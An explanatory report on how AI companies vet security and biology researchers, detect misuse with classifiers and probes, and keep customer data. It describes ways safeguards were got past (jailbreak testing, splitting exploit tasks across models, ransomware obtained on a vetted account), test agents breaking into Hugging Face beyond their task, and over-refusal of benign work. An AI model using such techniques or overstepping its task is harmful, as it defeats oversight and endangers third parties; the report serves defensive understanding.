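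An established testing firm can qualify with one item, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such an item needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. It sets no target time for Specialized Access because it reviews those applications with the US government.

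Anthropic asks for evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It relies more on trust for account security, where organisations only have to attest that they run background checks or use company devices. Anthropic can enforce some other rules automatically. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in Claude Console, the company's site for API customers, loses its special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Red Team and Specialized customers there must also turn off all API keys, which are long-lived and can be stolen. Defense customers must do the same from December 15, 2026.

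Even for approved customers, every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline, and the safeguards may still block some permitted work by mistake. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data to watch for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero data retention (ZDR), but only for internal work. Under ZDR, Anthropic does not keep prompts and answers after processing them.

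### Serving outside clients

Approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems, and independent bug hunting that follows the software owner's rules. A security firm that wants to use the programme for clients needs further approval for each service or product.

Anthropic currently accepts applications for two ways a firm can use Claude to serve clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, the client uses defensive software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. For these products, the firm needs Defense Access with data retention turned on. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients write their own prompts, and it can remove a firm that serves clients without approval.

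Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone has direct access to a model, because they can try to steer it towards harm. A person who receives only a suggested patch has fewer opportunities for misuse. Anthropic applied the same idea to its product Claude Security, which lets business customers scan code they own with Mythos 5 but not prompt the model themselves. Customers can therefore benefit from Mythos without full vetting. It still matters whose code they scan, because a list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker.

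### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme now operates as Daybreak, which has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026. The details below come from OpenAI's current help page.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and fixes | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits, vulnerability research |
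| Models | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals on more general models, including Astra, plus specialised cyber models |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Business and enterprise organisations |
| Evidence | Identity check for individuals; organisations may have to describe their security work and intended use | Separate approval with stronger verification |
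| Users | The approved individual, or staff and projects chosen by the organisation | Staff and projects chosen by the organisation |
| Account security | Individuals need at least one physical security key | Stronger access controls; GPT-6 Cyber also needs approved network addresses |
| Data retention | Approval does not include ZDR | Approval does not include ZDR |

The tiers differ partly in whether they loosen only the classifiers or also the model's trained refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the tiers, said that Blue removed the separate guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model at the time, but left the model's trained refusals in place. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

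Blue has since fallen behind OpenAI's strongest general models. Blue customers do not get fewer refusals on Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, although OpenAI says it is working on extending the Astra exemption to them. A researcher who has passed the identity check and bought a security key may therefore have to choose between the latest model and one that refuses less.

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it for particular staff or projects, so approving a large company does not loosen the safeguards for all its employees. OpenAI's rules on clients are stricter than Anthropic's. Customers may not extend Daybreak to outside users or build it into products, and OpenAI refers companies that want to do either to a separate partner programme. Customers can test a system they don't own if they have explicit authorisation.

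### The completion-rate test

OpenAI tested the effect of the tiers internally with requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, compared with 57.3% for the previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% under Daybreak Blue and 1.5% with standard safeguards.

Removing the outer guardrails therefore made almost no difference on these requests, because the model still refused nearly all of them. OpenAI designed the test around work it reserves for Red, so the result is weak evidence of how useful Blue is for the code reviews and malware analysis that most defenders do.

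The test also does not measure the quality of the answers. A customer who switches to GPT-5.6-Cyber gets fewer refusals but not always better work. In OpenAI's other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities and did best in the standard version of a harder exploit test.

The completion rate also doesn't measure whether OpenAI is approving the right people. A rate of 95.0% is good for an authorised penetration tester, but it would also help a thief who took over the tester's account. To measure how well vetting separates the two, the test would have to include the customer's identity and authority.

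Some evidence suggests that the cyber model helps defenders. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google. Google fixed a high-severity flaw as a result. But OpenAI's own staff did this work, and the testimonials in the announcement come from customers it selected for early access.

### GPT-6 Cyber

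OpenAI released its next cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5, 2026. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its risk framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at High. An early search of the Firefox browser with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classed as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

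Access to GPT-6 Cyber is narrower than for the earlier models. OpenAI began with a select group of Red customers and planned to include the rest over the following weeks. According to its help page, customers still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, while every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from approved networks, so a stolen login is less useful outside them.

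GPT-6 Cyber also addresses a risk that vetting customers can't remove. An honest customer may give an AI agent a legitimate task, and the agent may attack a system outside the agreed targets. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives the model a hard assignment and surrounds it with easily hacked services that it is not supposed to touch. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber broke this restriction in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and real networks will contain tempting targets that the test does not.

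### Access for biologists

Biology has the same dual-use problem. A detailed answer about how a virus infects cells could help a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

The programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. Approved institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. The route is much narrower than Daybreak's because a biologist working alone has no account representative to ask for an application.

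Anthropic's approval for security work does not lift its safeguards for biological research, which remain in force in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, even Specialized Access. The separation is sensible, because a certificate in penetration testing is no evidence that someone can safely handle information about dangerous viruses.

### How good is the vetting?

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton (2026) describes applying to Anthropic's vetted access programme in April 2026 after the company's safeguards blocked a question about a software tool. Anthropic approved the application within days and warned that ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data for payment, was still off limits. Claude nevertheless wrote ransomware on the approved account. Helton described the vetting as not "exactly robust"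 and compared it with the customer checks that banks must carry out.

That was one person's experience with a version of the programme that Anthropic has since replaced. Under the new tiers, Anthropic requires more evidence for more dangerous work, which addresses part of the complaint. Approval for Defense Access is still meant to take only two days, and Anthropic can't learn much about an individual's intentions in that time. Helton's ransomware test points to a different weakness, which better vetting would not fix. If the remaining safeguards don't enforce the prohibitions, an approved customer can simply ignore them.

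Approved accounts also attract thieves because their safeguards are already loosened. *Openai daybreak security ai*, an unofficial copy of a Verge story on thevergetoday.pages.dev, mentions that at least a few unauthorised parties gained access to Mythos Preview despite the restrictions. The source is weak and doesn't detail how much access they had.

Both companies have responded to the risk of theft with stricter account security. OpenAI disables password login for individuals in Daybreak and requires a physical key, so a thief with only a stolen password can't get in. But a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. These measures do less against a dishonest employee who logs in normally. Anthropic's background checks and user limits reduce that risk, and monitoring has to address the rest.

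### Who gets left out

Vetting favours people who can produce the right documents. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting access is a practical response to dual-use capability, but objects that large companies get protection while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on have no comparable budget. These maintainers also have to deal with the flaws that everyone else's AI tools find.

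The providers have partly addressed this. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept individuals into their lower tiers, and Anthropic says open-source maintainers may apply. Anthropic has also offered free security scans to open-source projects and $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. But an independent researcher who specialises in writing exploits can't apply for either company's higher tier without an organisation, however good their record.

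Free scans can also add to a maintainer's work, because someone has to read every report. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a very widely used data transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. For a small project, money for a person to check and fix flaws may be more useful than access to another model that finds them.

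Vetted access is open to some foreign researchers but not all. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries, and Glasswing's June expansion shows that Anthropic was willing to give its most restricted model to organisations abroad. But its ownership rule excludes organisations controlled from places such as China, even if their work is purely defensive. A foreign power company that needs Specialized Access also has to pass a review involving the US government, and some governments may not want to describe weaknesses in their power grids to officials of another country, even a friendly one.

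### Who decides

The programmes give private companies considerable influence over who can defend themselves with the best tools. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets AI companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. A security firm with access may be able to build products that rivals without it can't match.

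Anthropic has since published its criteria, so its decisions are easier to predict than when it chose Glasswing's members. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access, and that it expects to broaden access as verification and monitoring improve. Both replies help, but the companies still judge the applications. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which a large vendor can do more easily than a small hospital. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also reviews the new application.

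## Detecting misuse in what customers send

Vetting determines how strict the safeguards are for a particular customer, but the provider still has to judge what that customer sends, usually fast enough that an honest user notices no delay. No single check does this reliably, so providers use several. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this as defence in depth, in which one check may catch what another misses. It also reports that skilled attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time in tests of prompt injection, which means giving a model text designed to get round its safeguards.

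### The route of a suspicious request

If someone with an ordinary account asks Claude Fable 5.1 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server, the first obstacle is the model itself, which Anthropic has trained to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test of this training with the outer safeguards switched off. The test used single harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer 94.67% of the time through the API with no added instructions, and 99.53% of the time in Anthropic's chat app, which adds its own safety instructions. The grading was strict, and some failures were answers that discouraged the user but included too much practical detail. Still, the model failed on about one request in 200 even with the chat app's instructions, and a persistent user can make more than 200 requests.

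A fast check runs on all traffic while the model works on the request. For Fable 5.1, this is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of the text. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the check on Claude Opus 5 works similarly and covers everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. A developer can therefore set it off with a file that somebody else wrote. OpenAI's fast check for biology is simpler. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a quick model that decides only whether the text is about biology.

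The fast check does not need to be very accurate because it does not block anything. It passes suspicious requests to a slower, more accurate classifier, which for Fable 5.1 is a separate language model. Anthropic combines the two results to decide whether to intervene.

An intervention can block the request and return an error message instead of an answer. With Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic more often reroutes the request to the older Opus 4.8, which it calls a fallback, and tells the user. Rerouting still gives honest users an answer without giving attackers more help than Opus 4.8 already offered. The vetted customers described in the previous section face fewer of these interventions.

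The provider can also count how many flags each account receives. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, describes how the company does this for its most capable cyber models. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews the account. If a business uses per-user identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI warns that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

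Human review comes last because it is slow and intrusive. Unlike a classifier that checks a single exchange, a reviewer can consider the customer's stated business and other requests. OpenAI employees did this kind of review when they looked at the Tumbler Ridge user's posts.

### How developers train the classifiers

Anthropic's method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The developer starts with a "constitution", a set of rules on which content is harmful and which is acceptable. A language model then uses the rules to write many example requests and answers of both kinds. The developer alters these examples to add variety and mixes in large amounts of harmless text, so that the classifier trained on them learns what ordinary use looks like.

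The main advantage of this method is flexibility. Real requests for help with nerve agents are rare, so a developer who had to wait for them would always be late in updating the classifier. With synthetic examples, the developer can rewrite a rule, generate new training data and retrain the classifier within weeks.

Anthropic adapted the method for cybersecurity. It collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) that worried it most. Automated attackers then tried to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic added their attempts to the training data. It gave extra weight to tasks in which the model takes a long series of actions, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

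The classifiers for Fable 5 have to distinguish four categories of security work, which Anthropic has published with examples.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on an ordinary Fable 5 account |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
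| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to intervene. A lower cut-off catches more misuse but also flags more honest work. Anthropic deliberately sets the cut-off low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests its safety margin. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the cut-off may unlock only something harmless.

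An episode in June 2026 shows how stricter detection can disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the gain in safety was small because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It had an interest in playing down the danger, because the US government had restricted its models over the report. If its tests were right, though, the new classifier interrupted honest programmers more often in order to block help that was available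 from other models.

### The Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

The 2025 system used two classifiers, one to check the customer's prompt and one to check the answer while the model was generating it. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which Cunningham and colleagues give as the reasons it was hard to deploy. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 of them, probably nearly all from honest users.

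Using separate classifiers also left a gap, because the classifier that read the answer never saw the question. An answer that looks innocent on its own can be dangerous as a reply to a particular question, and Cunningham's team at Anthropic found that attackers could exploit this. Some of the attacks made the model much less useful, with two of them cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find methods that did less damage to the answers.

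The team replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. The team then made the system cheaper, first by adding a small classifier to screen all traffic and then by using a probe for the screening.

Paid testers attacked each version. They had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would work on all eight. A language model graded the answers against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the criteria as an unguarded model's answer did. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

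| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per million test queries | Computing cost, with the older design as 100% | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.71 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.85 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.78 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
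| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 5.05 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first row is the team's own implementation of the older design, with a different cut-off, so its refusal rate is lower than the original's 0.38%. The costs are relative to that implementation, not to running the main model. If the older design still added about 23% to computing costs, the newest would add less than 1%.

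The evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence that the last system is harder to beat. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. They would have found three or four at the older design's rate, and one or two at the two-stage system's rate. The difference from the two-stage system could easily be luck, especially as the team changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

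The results for universal jailbreaks are more encouraging. Testers found four attacks on the older design that worked on all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none in 1,736 hours of work on the final system. But paid testers had also found none against the two-stage system before experts outside the payment scheme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

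Anthropic built the classifiers for its Fable models in a similar way. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that a public bounty scheme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. For Fable 5.1, the testing company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. According to Anthropic's system card, the attacker got useful information on two, both dual-use. A well-funded attacker can spend far longer than any of these testers did, and Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it can detect attackers before they use one at scale.

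### Classifiers that use a model's internal activity

As a language model reads and writes, it represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. These numbers, called activations, carry information about what the text means in context. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + constant

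A high score means that the activations resemble those the model produces in harmful exchanges. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already calculated the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

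A naive probe gives too many false alarms because one odd word can briefly raise the score. The team therefore trained the probe on the average score over 16 tokens, so that only a sustained run of suspicious text counts. The training data also labels a whole conversation as harmful, even if it begins with ordinary chemistry homework and only ends with instructions for a weapon. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to flag the homework. The team instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe itself scored as most harmful, so the probe could give the harmless opening a low score. Both changes reduced the share of attacks that succeeded.

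The best probe let through roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, nearly matching a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The attackers had made these attempts against other systems, so the test does not show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

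Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. That difference is very valuable because real misuse is rare. In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the two scores with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier.

### Why most alarms are false

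In an invented example, a provider handles 100 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. This produces 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing all the alarms would take more than 16,000 hours.

Suppose the provider now sends the flagged sessions to a second, independent check that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so around 8% of the alarms are real, and the reviewers need about 180 hours. But the two checks together miss about 14 of the 100 malicious sessions, compared with five for the first check alone.

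The calculation depends heavily on the two checks being independent, meaning that a harmless session wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. In practice, the sessions that reach the second check are the hard cases, such as a student's question about how anthrax spreads or a programmer's test of their own login page. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably flag the same cases. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%, 20,000 would remain, and only about one alarm in 230 would be real.

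Cunningham and colleagues measured this tendency on recorded attacks. The scores of two classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a probe and a classifier, even though the developers had trained all of them on the same kind of data. Checks that use different evidence, such as internal activity, account history and payment details, should therefore be more useful than another classifier of the same type.

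This arithmetic is also why providers respond differently to different levels of evidence. Sending 100,000 harmless sessions to a slightly weaker model only annoys customers, but a provider could not justify banning 100,000 honest customers or reporting them to the police.

### What Fable 5's false-positive figures count

Anthropic's published figures on how often its safeguards interrupt people measure different things. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every session with at least one fallback, justified or not, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the table above, which counts refused queries about a much narrower set of weapons topics. A long session gives the classifiers many chances to intervene, and Fable 5's safeguards also covered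 cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model.

Fallback rates also vary widely between users around the 5% average. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a security engineer might see one every hour. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that it rejected a request to "write secure code", according to SC Media. Fallbacks also affected independent organisations' attempts to test the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench, so those tests did not measure Fable 5's own ability.

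Osmani's favourite example, given in a note on a personal website, was the question "what's your favorite lobe-finned fish?", which went to the weaker model because it concerned biology. Osmani suspected that pressure from the government's export-control review had made the filter too sensitive. Anthropic says it chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The fish question may therefore have been caught by a very broad rule more than by a classifier error, in which case better accuracy alone would not have fixed the problem.

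On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the rule. It rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the total number of biology-related fallbacks, including those that were not mistaken, fell by about 85% in its own testing across its products. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use the model for their research.

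The cybersecurity figure came with Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's more exact wording, which compares the new safeguards with the previous ones on Fable 5 for users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The figure is an average, so a developer who works on attack tools may have noticed little change.

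ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the same 60% as a cut in false positives, but also quotes Anthropic's explanation that part of it came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 could not do freely. The improvement therefore includes any requests that the old classifier correctly blocked under the old rules and the new one allows. Part of the cut may also have come from reversing the extra false alarms that Anthropic introduced in June, if its comparison used that month's stricter classifier.

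A percentage cut in interruptions does not show how many remain. Anthropic said in its September system card that Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did, because the company wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Its page on *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version, still warns that many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models. The interruptions also have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that some of his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

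### Tasks split into innocent-looking pieces

Even a perfect classifier of single requests would miss some misuse, because a harmful project can consist of requests that are harmless on their own. Someone planning to break into a company's network might ask about its software on Monday, ask for help debugging a script on Wednesday and ask how administrators store backups on Friday, all requests that thousands of honest people make every week.

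The contractor Trajectory Labs encountered this when it tested Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's system card, its testers spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain exploits for publicly known flaws. They never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten cases, the testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of the ten produced a working exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results unaided, which would mean that Fable 5.1 had added little. Still, in those four cases, no single request to Fable 5.1 revealed what the testers were doing.

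A provider can do more when the pieces are all in one account, because it can add up the evidence over time. In another invented example, each session of a hostile project has a 10% chance of raising a flag, and each ordinary session has a 0.1% chance. A single flag is almost useless as evidence. After 20 sessions, however, about 61% of hostile accounts will have at least two flags, compared with about one in 5,000 ordinary accounts.

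This calculation also assumes that flags are independent, so it can make honest specialists look like attackers. A penetration tester's sessions resemble one another, so someone whose work triggers one flag will probably trigger dozens. Counting flags therefore separates attackers from novelists much better than it separates them from security professionals. To tell attackers from security professionals, the provider needs a human reviewer or what it learned when it vetted the customer.

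Splitting a task across accounts makes it harder to detect. Ansari lists queries spread across many false identities as a threat to monitoring. The provider then has to work out which accounts belong together, as Anthropic did with the copying campaign against Claude. This requires records of past traffic. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that extend over many requests.

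When an attacker splits a task across providers, each company sees only part of it. Companies can compare what they know about suspicious actors, as some did in the copying case, but routinely pooling customers' conversations would seriously invade other customers' privacy. If one of the models runs on the attacker's own computer, no provider has a record of that part of the task.

### Finding patterns without reading every chat

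Linking activity over time requires the provider to look at many innocent conversations. It can limit the intrusion by studying traffic in bulk. Anthropic's system for this, described in *Clio* (2024), uses AI models to summarise patterns in millions of conversations, so that staff don't have to read the conversations. The paper compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

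*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Clio works. A model first writes a short description of what each user asked for, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar descriptions, discards groups with too few chats or users (fewer than 50 chats, for example), and summarizes each remaining group. Another model grades the summaries for privacy from 1 (contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (contains only general details).

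Grouping and summarizing requests can reveal misuse that nobody knew to look for. A malware classifier will not detect a new type of investment scam, but a group of 3,000 nearly identical requests for letters from a fictitious bank would stand out in a list of summaries. Staff could then investigate that group. Similar methods can help measure false positives. Anthropic checked Fable 5.1's classifiers by having a model grade a sample of vulnerability-finding traffic, using a privacy-preserving aggregation method.

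The privacy protections also limit what Clio can find. A lone attacker with an unusual project will not belong to a group of 50, so the system discards the evidence before anyone sees it. The protections are also imperfect, since *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from the summaries. Lowering the minimum group size would make rare misuse easier to spot, but each summary would then describe fewer people and reveal more about them.

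## Keeping customers' data long enough to find misuse

To count an account's flags over several weeks, or to group similar requests as Clio does, a provider needs a record of what customers sent. If it deletes each exchange after answering, it can still judge exchanges one at a time, but it can't compare exchanges from different days.

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want the provider to keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes feedback from more than 100 business customers, many of which work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If another company starts holding their data, they may have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. A law firm that has put a client's merger plans into a prompt would also struggle to explain why someone at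 an AI company might read them.

### What OpenAI keeps by default

OpenAI records API use in abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as classifier results. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

OpenAI customers can apply for one of two exemptions that keep their content out of these logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes the content from the logs but still lets the customer use features that store data. Zero data retention (ZDR) also stops OpenAI from saving answers for later use, even if the customer's software requests it. With either exemption, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

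ZDR does not cover uploaded files, batch jobs or fine-tuning, so OpenAI may store a hospital's uploaded files until the hospital deletes them. OpenAI may also keep encrypted working data from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests.

All of OpenAI's retention options make an exception for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files with a classifier, and if the classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. The law requires the company to report apparent cases, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). AI providers therefore have a duty to report this material, much as banks must report suspicious transactions.

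Anthropic's ZDR agreements also have exceptions for legal requirements and for combating misuse. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, so it can count the flags on an account after deleting the text that caused them. But it can't later check whether the flags were right.

### The dispute over the 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company now keeps prompts and answers from these models for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many requests, such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Organisations with ZDR could keep it for older models but had to turn on retention wherever they wanted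 to use the new ones.

Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that the reviewer can't alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the data stays with the cloud company.

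A 30-day window still favours a patient attacker. In the previous section's invented example, each hostile session had a 10% chance of raising a flag, so 20 sessions had about a 61% chance of raising at least two. An attacker who runs one session a week has only four or five in any 30-day window, which lowers the chance of at least two flags to between 5% and 8%. Keeping flagged records for longer reduces this problem but does not help with sessions that raised no flag.

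PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that business customers objected to the rule, concerned about how Anthropic would store and review their information. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be "unpopular" and would endanger its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

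OpenAI did not do the same. On August 19, about a week after the risk report, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across interactions without giving its staff access to customers' content. OpenAI presented the system as a way to keep offering ZDR with its most advanced models.

On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The Stack reported that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but could do so in their own cloud accounts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) less exactly described the company as backing away from its data retention requirement.

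Until the new system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so it was willing to temporarily give up some of the records it had called essential in August. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this offer to applications that an organisation uses internally, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for example in response to misuse.

### What the companies have released since

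The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had published little technical detail by the time of the August preview. OpenAI promised a rollout and a white paper in September. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by the AI consultancy Convective, dates the start of the phased rollout to September 22. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for API customers with ZDR and referred them to a technical white paper. To use it, customers have to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

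Anthropic's system seems less far along. The company had aimed to make it broadly available in the autumn, but in late November its page on covered models still described a phased rollout. The temporary ZDR arrangement was still in place and now included Fable 5.2. The request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that completing it does not guarantee access.

### How Private Safety Processing works

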